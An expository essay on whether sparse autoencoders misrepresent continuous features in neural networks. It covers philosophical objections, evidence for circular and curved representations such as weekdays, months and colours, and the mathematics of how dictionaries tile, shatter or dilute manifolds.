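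A quantity that varies smoothly can still have a real dividing line. When water cools from 1°C to −1°C, its temperature passes through every value in between, but it normally freezes on the way and its density drops by about 8 per cent. Unlike "cold", the category "ice" therefore marks a physical change. If a network's activations formed separate clusters, or its output changed abruptly at some value, a latent with a boundary there would also mark a real change.

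The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a different reply that doesn't depend on clumps. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he treats a concept as a region of a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of colours. He proposes that natural properties occupy convex regions, so that anything between two reds is also red. One way to produce such regions is to pick a typical example of each category and assign every point to the nearest one. If the typical temperatures are 5 degrees for "cold", 18 for "mild" and 30 for "hot", the boundaries fall at 11.5 and 24. A 23-degree day then counts as mild, but its position on the scale still shows that it is almost hot.

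The boundaries in this scheme depend on the examples. If the example of "hot" moves from 30 to 34 degrees, the boundary between "hot" and "mild" moves from 24 to 26. Gärdenfors can accept this because the categories are added to the continuous space and don't replace it.

A TopK autoencoder with one active latent divides activation space in a similar way. If its encoder weights equal its decoder directions and its offsets are zero, the highest-scoring latent is the one whose direction makes the smallest angle with the activation. The angles between decoder directions also preserve some of the geometry, but a list of labels leaves them out, so labelling the latents adds further discreteness.

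A third reply is that engineers routinely approximate continuous quantities with discrete codes. If we divide the range from 0 to 40 degrees into n equal intervals and report each value as the midpoint of its interval, the error is at most 20/n degrees. The maximum error is half a degree with 40 intervals and less than 0.02 degrees with 1,024, which can be numbered with ten binary digits. Each additional digit halves this maximum.

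The sampling theorem is an answer to Bergson's complaint about the gaps between snapshots. If a signal contains no frequencies above some limit, regular samples at more than twice that frequency determine the whole signal, including everything between the samples. Compact discs rely on this, with 44,100 samples per second for sounds up to roughly 20,000 hertz. The samples are only enough when combined with the assumption about frequencies, whose role is rather like that of the moving film in Bergson's projector.

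Approximating a continuous quantity with many narrow categories is a strong answer to the objection that categories lose information, but it doesn't address the objection that the categories get mistaken for real kinds. Dividing a temperature scale into 1,024 intervals doesn't mean there are 1,024 kinds of weather. A person trying to understand the weather would also probably learn more from the temperature itself than from the names of a thousand intervals.

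### Dogs, greyhounds and Funes

In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, made a version of this complaint about what they called the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the idea that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of latents would describe the network completely. The researcher wasn't sure how many colleagues would defend the hypothesis when it was stated explicitly, but thought that many research plans depended on it.

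One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both concepts, it isn't obvious which is simpler, or whether a network should give each its own direction or treat one as a variation on the other. A larger dictionary doesn't help. If a network stores three colours and three shapes as six separate features, a dictionary with spare latents might learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and hide the fact that the network combines colours with shapes.

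The DeepMind researcher compares the result to Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man with a perfect memory who tries to give every number its own name, such as "the Whale". His system loses nothing, but nobody could do arithmetic with it. Funes also dislikes the word "dog", because it covers both the dog he sees from the side at 3.14 and the dog he sees from the front a minute later. James complained that concepts leave too much out, but Funes, who leaves out almost nothing, can't generalise.

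These examples are good evidence that there is no single correct list of concepts, but they are little evidence about continuity, since breeds and coloured shapes are separate items to begin with.

Another difficulty is that a latent's meaning may depend on what the network does with it. The researcher takes this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use. In some small language models, certain latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. The passages that most strongly activated these latents across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. Both descriptions may be right, for different computations. A program's loop counter is a more extreme case. It matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input, so a search through strongly activating texts might never reveal the role of a latent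 that worked like one.

The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, without an internal representation of it. A chess player might look up a mental rule for how knights move, but something then has to apply the rule, and if that always required another rule, the player would never move. At some point, the system must behave correctly without consulting a rule. The DeepMind researcher adds the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that may prefer one move because it has searched many continuations. The preference can be found, but perhaps no part of the program represents the reasons for it.

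Tacit knowledge would be missing from a manifold as well as from a list of latents. Dennett's point therefore limits every method that looks for represented features, whether discrete or continuous. It matters most to people who hope a complete list of features could guarantee safety. The DeepMind researcher still accepted the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis and kept working with sparse autoencoders.

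### What experiments on a network can decide

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which can mean something inside a network or something in the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, what the information is about.

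The distinction exposes a gap in the argument against sparse autoencoders, because continuous content doesn't need a continuous vehicle. A digital thermometer represents a continuous temperature with separate digits, and a needle that can point anywhere on a dial might indicate one of five gears. Similarly, a network may represent continuously varying colours in steps, or arrange sharply distinct categories along a curve. Even if Bergson was right that the world is continuous, the first premise would still need evidence from the network's activations.

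Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level, and feature splitting might likewise give several descriptions that are useful for different purposes. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By this standard, calling a division "artificial" is a weaker criticism, because a division that suits a purpose needn't be false. But a dictionary does badly by the same standard if it leads someone to predict a sudden change in the network's behaviour and the behaviour changes smoothly.

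Of the four claims, the claim that information is lost is the easiest to test. Researchers can check whether a quantity can be recovered from the latents' strengths as precisely as from the original activation, and whether the network behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction. They can test for invented boundaries by varying a quantity in small steps. If latents switch on and off at points where the network's later computations change smoothly, the boundaries come from the dictionary.

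Reification is an error people make, so an experiment can test only the belief behind it, that a latent is a unit of the network. If a latent is such a unit, changing it alone should have a consistent effect, and other dictionaries should contain it too. Similarly, as Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that information in a language model's activations isn't a belief unless the model uses it, and interpretability researchers then intervened on the activations to find out whether it did.

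Researchers can test only part of the objection that sparse autoencoders reduce change to a series of fixed states. They can check whether treating each token separately misses patterns that run through a sentence. But they can't test Bergson's deeper thesis that no series of states, however dense, amounts to a change, because each measurement would only give them another state.

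## Which quantities do networks represent as continuous?

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and researchers have reported similar curves for months, years, colours and places. The circle shows that the network represents the order of the days, including that Sunday is next to Monday, but not that it represents anything between them. Much of the evidence for continuous features has the same limitation.

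### Features that can't be split

The usual definition of a multi-dimensional feature comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature there is a function that gives a vector of numbers for every input on which it is active. To see whether a two-dimensional feature is really two simpler ones, rotate and shift the axes and call the new coordinates a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes gives one of these results:

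- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The points form two separate groups, one of which lies entirely on the line b = 0. A feature for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis is like this.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes works. A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible because its coordinates, a and b, constrain each other (if a is 1, b has to be 0) and because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

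Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two scores. One is the lowest mutual information between a and b under any rotation, and the other is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a line. They sorted the latents of a GPT-2 autoencoder into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions and scored the activations that each cluster reconstructed. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

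This definition doesn't require continuity. The weekday cluster ranked 9th even though its points sat at the corners of a heptagon, with none in between.

Olah discussed this work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He separated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and he considers the second claim much more important. A circle of weekdays is compatible with the second claim if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives its intensity.

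One could probably describe any multi-dimensional feature as several one-dimensional features that occur together, so it is less obvious what makes a feature multi-dimensional. Olah suggests continuity as a reason to prefer the multi-dimensional description. If a network represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. The weekday circle qualifies as multi-dimensional under the definition based on splitting, but whether it qualifies under Olah's suggestion depends on what lies between the days.

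### Calendar arithmetic

A network might not use a shape that appears in a plot of its activations. To check this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite having the circles, so having a circle isn't enough to do the task.

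They then found the plane in which the activations for the starting day formed a circle. They moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the day the model used depended on the angle.

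Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers and then converts the sum, rather than turning around a circle like the hand of a clock. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the unconverted sum, such as 14 (or occasionally 114), in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never gave a month. Turning around a circle of twelve would not have produced a 14 to copy. A circular representation of the answer appears only several layers after the addition.

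The two results are compatible if the circle stores which month the prompt mentions and a general addition mechanism computes the answer. The interventions therefore show that the models use the position on the circle, but not that they use the circle's continuity.

### How similarity becomes distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For colour, the values could be hues and the distance could be measured around the colour wheel. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the directions depends only on the distance d. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

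For small distances, the similarity is then about 1 − sd², where s is a constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 × similarity, which gives

2 − 2(1 − sd²) = 2sd²

A small change d in the value therefore moves the representation by √(2s) × d. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the path through the values.

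Suppose that representations are vectors of length one, and that a change of one degree in temperature lowers their similarity from 1 to 0.98. Each degree then moves the representation by 0.2, so a range of 30 degrees needs a path of length 6. Two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the path has to bend. Modell and colleagues also suggest that bending is useful. Later layers use activations mostly through weighted sums, and a curve that passes through more dimensions lets a weighted sum compute more functions of the value, such as its square.

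Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on years in GPT-2. The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When the researchers measured time as log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in time. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates, the correlation with ordinary calendar distance was 0.97, while colours fitted only weakly.

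### From word counts to a circle

Modell and colleagues assume that networks represent similar values with similar directions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces this similarity to the training text. Its proofs concern word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other.

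For two words i and j, let M(i, j) be roughly the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Training makes the dot product of the words' vectors approximate M(i, j). Number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that M depends only on the gap between two months, counted around the year:

M(i, j) = C(i − j), with C(d) = C(−d)

In Wikipedia this is close to true. Now take a wave that completes k cycles per year, and compute for each month i the sum of the wave's values at all months j, weighted by M(i, j). Writing j as i − d gives

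Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i − d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12)

where λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), and both sums run over the twelve gaps. The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d). The matrix M therefore returns the same wave, multiplied by λₖ. A sine wave with k cycles also comes back multiplied by λₖ.

It follows that M(i, j) is a sum of waves in the gap i − j, with sizes proportional to λₖ. Since cos(A − B) = cos A cos B + sin A sin B, each wave with k from 1 to 5 is the dot product of two points on a circle. The vector for month i then contains, for each of these waves, the pair of coordinates

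√(λₖ/6) × (cos(2πki/12), sin(2πki/12))

With k = 1, the months go around a circle once in calendar order. Higher values of k add ripples in other dimensions.

An example with invented numbers shows why the circle dominates. Let C be 3 for a month with itself and fall by 1 for each month of separation, reaching −3 for months six apart. Then λ₁ is about 14.9, λ₃ is 2, λ₅ is about 1.1 and the rest are zero, so the main circle accounts for 83 per cent of the variance.

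The derivation places twelve words on a circle without using any value between January and February, and it would do the same for any twelve items with this pattern of co-occurrence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In one example, the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales form interleaved circles, and the predicted positions match the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The set contains only those 24 chords, so nothing in it corresponds to the points between neighbouring ones.

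Another experiment by Karkada and colleagues is better evidence for an underlying continuous variable. They erased all the information about which months occur together, and the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December", and "beach", which occurs more often near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Seasonal words can peak at any point in the year, so together they could represent the time of year more finely than the twelve month names do.

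The theory doesn't cover how a large language model adjusts a word's vector to its context, such as when it separates the month "May" from the verb. Karkada and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted shapes in Google's Gemma 2 2B, including an open curve for historical years. In word embeddings, that curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much text about them.

### Colours, stars and genomes

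Researchers have reported many quantities that neural networks represent as continuous. In language models, these include places, temperatures, ages, and the number of characters so far in a line of text. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations for stars and other celestial objects in seven language models, and in five of them found the patterns their theory predicts for points on a sphere.

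*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 survey by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds cases from other fields. Image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and they preserve the spatial arrangement of objects. A genomic model places the tree of life on a curved manifold. In a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect which genes are active), researchers found a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers along a curve. Goodfire also trained a small model on images of a car in a valley, and its activations formed a string ordered by the car's position. The car can be anywhere along the slope, so its position has intermediate values, unlike days of the week.

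Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure undeniable. That seems fair, but the list doesn't show that all these features are continuous, because a tree branches and a curve can pass through separate points.

Some quantities don't form a neat curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tests several ordered quantities in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. Simple classifiers could read indentation and table columns with more than 94 per cent accuracy. The size of a number was harder to read, needed four or five dimensions, and showed no clear progression from small to large when plotted.

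### Could the curves come from the analysis?

Most of these plots use principal component analysis, which can produce curves from data that contain no cycle. In a random walk, for example, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Positions at nearby times are therefore similar, and this alone makes the principal components smooth waves. Plotting one wave against another produces loops, as *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) calls the general problem "phantom oscillations". These oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, with the slower ones explaining more of the variance.

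Karkada and colleagues don't refute this objection, since their derivation uses much the same mathematics. A smooth decline in similarity is enough to produce the waves. The similarity is a real property of the network, but the loop in the plot adds little to it. When Storan and colleagues shuffled the labels, the match for their predicted circles of months fell from 0.96 to 0.35. The arrangement is therefore not due to chance, but a smooth decline in similarity could still explain it. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are the best reply to the objection, because an effect of plotting couldn't change a model's answers.

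The prompts might also favour a smooth result. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the sentence "The month of the year is", followed by each month in turn. Only the month varies, so a plot of the differences can show little else. Their word embeddings partly address this concern, because they came from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia with no prompts. Engels and colleagues found their circles by searching an autoencoder's latents, without calendar prompts. The disorderly result for numbers also shows that varying one quantity doesn't guarantee a tidy curve.

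Researchers can also test several shapes instead of assuming a curve in advance. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares how well linear, circular and categorical arrangements fit the same activations. The best-fitting shape was usually the same in small and large models of one family. For the time of day, however, the activations formed a clear circle at one position in the prompt but no well-organised shape at another.

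### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

None of these replies addresses the objection that the seven weekdays are just seven separate points. Engels and colleagues tested it with prompts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In a late layer of Mistral, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time.

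Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts and concluded that they mean much less than they appear to. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekday about as far. The model did represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute at most. An equally large move along the direction separating early from late times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

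The space between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences made the day less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's ray rather than towards the other day. Separate latents for each day could describe this fairly well, since a latent's strength can track distance along a ray.

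Gupta and colleagues also looked at about 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday. The points for each day were widely scattered, and some lay between the days. But the preceding text shifted the points for all seven days in the same way, and once the researchers subtracted this shift, the points formed seven clusters. The network's later layers also responded least to small changes near the seven days and more strongly in between, though this is partly because the model's possible outputs include the names of weekdays.

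This is strong evidence against reading the weekday circle as continuous time. It is weaker evidence about other quantities, because weekdays are themselves discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other continuously varying concepts to future work. Years and colours are more promising candidates for continuous representation, since text names many more of their values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a language model's output changes smoothly as they move its activations between colours or temperatures.

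## What happens when a sparse autoencoder meets a continuous quantity?

Even the simplest continuous quantity, one that varies along a straight line, can force a sparse autoencoder to split it, because a latent's activation can't be negative.

### One line, two latents

Suppose a network stores temperature along a single direction, and five activations lie at 10, 12, 15, 22 and 30 on it. An autoencoder could put its offset at 10 and use one latent for everything above that, with strengths of 0, 2, 5, 12 and 20, which add up to 39. It could also put the offset at 15 and use two latents with opposite decoder directions. One would have strengths of 7 and 15 for the activations at 22 and 30, and the other would have strengths of 5 and 3 for those at 10 and 12, for a total of 30. Both versions reconstruct the data exactly, but the pair has the smaller total, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

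The total is the sum of the distances from the offset, so it is smallest when the offset is the median. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that a quantity on a line never needs more than two latents under this penalty. When the penalty is small, one latent is enough only if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. An ordinary sparse feature, which is absent from most inputs, therefore keeps a single latent.

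In the example, the boundary between the "cold" latent and the "warm" latent falls at the median of the training data. A few more hot days in the training text would move it, even if the network stayed the same. (In a real autoencoder, all features share a single offset vector, so the boundary may not fall exactly at the median.) The boundary is artificial but fairly harmless, since the strengths of the two latents together still give the exact temperature.

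Opposed pairs are common in real dictionaries. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They compared each latent with every other latent by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. A latent with an exact opposite scores 1, because −1 × −1 = 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found opposed pairs among 32,000 latents for the image model DINOv2.

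Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs in GPT-2 and suspected a failure of training, in which one latent cancels spurious activity in the other. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of a layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. This suggests that the network's activations contain directions that are in use most of the time.

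Some of these directions carry graded quantities. In early layers, several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Near the end of the network, the combined strength of one pair closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the information along that direction lowers the uncertainty. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

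### A circle with n latents

On a circle, two latents are no longer enough. Place n latents evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring decoder directions are δ = 2π/n apart. Now take a point at angle θ past one latent and before the next. To reconstruct it from these two neighbours, the strengths a and b must satisfy

a(1, 0) + b(cos δ, sin δ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

The second coordinate gives b = sin θ / sin δ, and substituting this into the first gives a = sin(δ − θ) / sin δ. With three or more latents, neither strength is negative, so two neighbouring latents can exactly reconstruct any point on the arc between them.

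The sparsity penalty depends on a + b. Averaged over the arc, this is

(1/δ) ∫ [sin(δ − θ) + sin θ] / sin δ dθ = 2 tan(δ/2) / δ

where θ runs from 0 to δ.

| Latents on the circle | Spacing | Average sum of the two strengths | Average squared error if only one latent may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 0.006 |

Four latents already reconstruct the circle perfectly, but adding more still lowers the penalty on the sum of their strengths. The reductions shrink quickly because the sum can't fall below 1. Directions of length one whose strengths add up to less than 1 can't reach a point at distance 1.

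Dorrell gives the general version of this result. As in the "puppy" example, one latent that points straight at an activation gives a lower loss than two that combine to reconstruct it. If latents are plentiful, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has a separate latent for every ray from the offset that contains data, and a circle has infinitely many such rays.

TopK doesn't penalize strengths, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. If two latents can be active at once, three latents on the circle are enough for perfect reconstruction, and a fourth brings no benefit. But in a real autoencoder, all the features in an activation share the limit on active latents. If the circle's latents are close enough together that one gives a tolerable error, as in the last column of the table, the second active latent can represent another feature.

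### What the encoder can manage

A one-layer encoder can only approximate these ideal strengths. At an angle φ from a latent's own direction, the latent's ideal strength is sin(δ − |φ|) / sin δ, which has a sharp peak at φ = 0. On the circle, however, the encoder's score is p cos φ + q, a smooth hump that ReLU cuts off at zero.

With four latents, the ideal strength is cos φ, which the encoder can match exactly. With eight, the encoder's activation curve is too wide if it equals 1 at the latent's own direction and 0 at its neighbours'. Halfway between two latents, it gives each a strength of 0.74 instead of 0.54, and the reconstruction lands 37 per cent too far from the centre. Training can find a better compromise, but the encoder can't match the ideal strengths exactly over these narrower arcs.

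The encoder can also reconstruct the circle exactly with eight latents if each one fires over half the circle at half its usual strength. Four latents are then active at almost every point, and their strengths add up to 1.273 on average, which is no lower than with a four-latent encoder. A one-layer encoder therefore has to trade off between narrow latents, which have a lower total strength but reconstruct the circle with a small error, and broad, overlapping latents, which reconstruct it well.

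Researchers call the encoder's shortfall from the best sparse code the amortisation gap, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats it as accuracy given up for the encoder's speed. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no one-layer encoder can recover every sparse code when the codes have more entries than the activations have dimensions. This is a worst-case result, so an encoder may still do well on most of the activations it receives in practice.

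### When tiling crowds out rarer features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on points from a circle, using ReLU and the original sparsity penalty. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, until the autoencoder was using dozens of latents to represent the circle.

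That would be merely untidy if latents were free, but a dictionary has a fixed number of them. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loss then splits into separate terms, and training amounts to choosing how many latents nᵢ to give each feature i so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

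Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when it has nᵢ latents. If every feature is either off or on with strength 1, its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one, and further latents don't reduce it. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the N most common features.

A manifold is different because its second, tenth and hundredth latents may all reduce the loss a little. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that the circle occurs on one token in ten. On the ideal figures above, going from 8 latents to 24 reduces the loss by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.049, or about 0.0005 per token, which is 0.00003 for each of the 16 new latents. A latent for an on-off feature reduces the loss by 0.9 times the feature's frequency. The 16 latents therefore reduce the loss more when used for the circle than when used for on-off features that each occur less than about once in 29,000 tokens,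 though someone reading the dictionary might well prefer the rare features.

To see what happens as dictionaries grow, Michaud and colleagues let two quantities follow power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a large α means that rare features are very rare. The loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β, so a small β means that tiling pays off slowly but for a long time. If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

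N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a very small β and all the others were on-off features. An autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented the manifold.

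Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with a β of roughly 0.05. But when Michaud and colleagues also let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature varied in intensity, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoders had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis.

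Dorrell's argument about rays would still favour more latents in that case, so the encoder is a likely reason for the difference. To fire only on a narrow arc, a latent needs a negative offset, which doesn't grow with the activation. For example, a latent that fires within 45 degrees of its direction at distance 1 fires within 69 degrees at distance 2 and not at all at distance 0.5. Broad latents without an offset work equally well at every distance.

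Michaud and colleagues think this result is probably the strongest argument against the worry, because the weekday circles in real models vary in intensity. They don't claim to know whether real dictionaries are in the harmful regime. In two of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, the frequency of the latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their model is −(1 + α), so the measured slopes would make α negative. If anything, that suggests the harmless regime. The latents' frequencies may in any case differ from those of the underlying features.

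They also looked for tiling directly, since latents packed along a curve should have nearly parallel decoder directions. Some Gemma Scope dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. But in the dictionary they examined, each of these neighbours was dead (it never fired in over 250 million tokens), so the pairs weren't dividing up a curve. An autoencoder for the image network Inception v1 had many more close neighbours, though some of those may be duplicates. The check can only find very fine tiling. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and it takes about 26 latents to reach 0.97.

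### Capture, shattering and dilution

Michaud and colleagues ask how many latents a manifold takes up. Bhalla and colleagues ask how those latents divide the work. They start from a generalised version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds out of a large collection:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each mᵢ is a position on one manifold, such as a particular hue, and fᵢ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. They call the model an additive mixture of manifolds and use it to prove results, without claiming that networks work this way.

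They describe three ways for latents to represent a manifold that spans k dimensions:

- In compact capture, one small group of latents, no more than k of them, reconstructs every point. The latents serve as coordinates.
- In shattering, which is tiling in its purest form, each latent fires on its own stretch, with little overlap. Moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on.
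- In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Many latents cover the same stretch, and no small group covers everything.

Neuroscientists have found codes like the last two in animal brains. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of a room, so the cells together indicate where the animal is.

The definition of compact capture is slightly too strict for ordinary autoencoders. Two latents with non-negative strengths can only represent points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on the offset needs at least three latents. The two-axis solution needs four, one for each direction along each axis. Opposed latents never fire together, even though the group is about as compact as it can be.

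Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem that gives three conditions under which compact capture should occur. The dictionary must contain k latents whose directions span exactly the manifold's subspace, the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the manifold must be small. For a circle, the similarity limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Under these conditions, an idealised procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit will reconstruct the manifold from those k latents, with an error of the same order as the autoencoder's. It picks latents one at a time by how well they match what is still unexplained, and recalculates their strengths after each choice.

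The theorem shows that a compact group works if training has put one in the dictionary, but it gives no reason to expect that training will do so. The idealised procedure can also use negative strengths, whereas an ordinary dictionary needs opposed pairs, whose cosine similarity of −1 breaks the condition on angles. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about trained autoencoders, and the experiments matter more.

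For a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds from eight shapes: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed these at random in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up positions on four of them. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, setting the number active per input between 3 and 25. To score compact capture, they chose a few latents for each manifold, discarded the other latents' activations, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the chosen latents retained.

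The score was highest with a budget of about 4. With smaller budgets, the autoencoders shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups, and with large ones they diluted them. The groups of latents that belong together were easiest to identify at budgets of around 8 to 16. That range seems more natural, because four of these shapes together take about ten coordinates on average. All three outcomes came from the same data and dictionary size, so how finely an autoencoder cuts up a manifold depends partly on the budget the researcher chooses.

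### Five autoencoders on one layer of Llama

In a real network, the number and dimensions of the manifolds are unknown, so nobody can choose a budget to suit them all. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used the original type, which penalizes the strengths of its latents, along with JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had 64 to 256 active per token. They analyzed the autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

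Bhalla and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on activations from prompts that varied one quantity at a time, including about 900 colours, 150 temperatures, 99 ages and 199 years. Principal component analysis described most of these sets well with a few directions, but the autoencoders needed many more latents. As the researchers allowed more latents for each manifold, reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans. This indicates that, on average across manifolds and types of autoencoder, the representation of a manifold was diluted across many latents.

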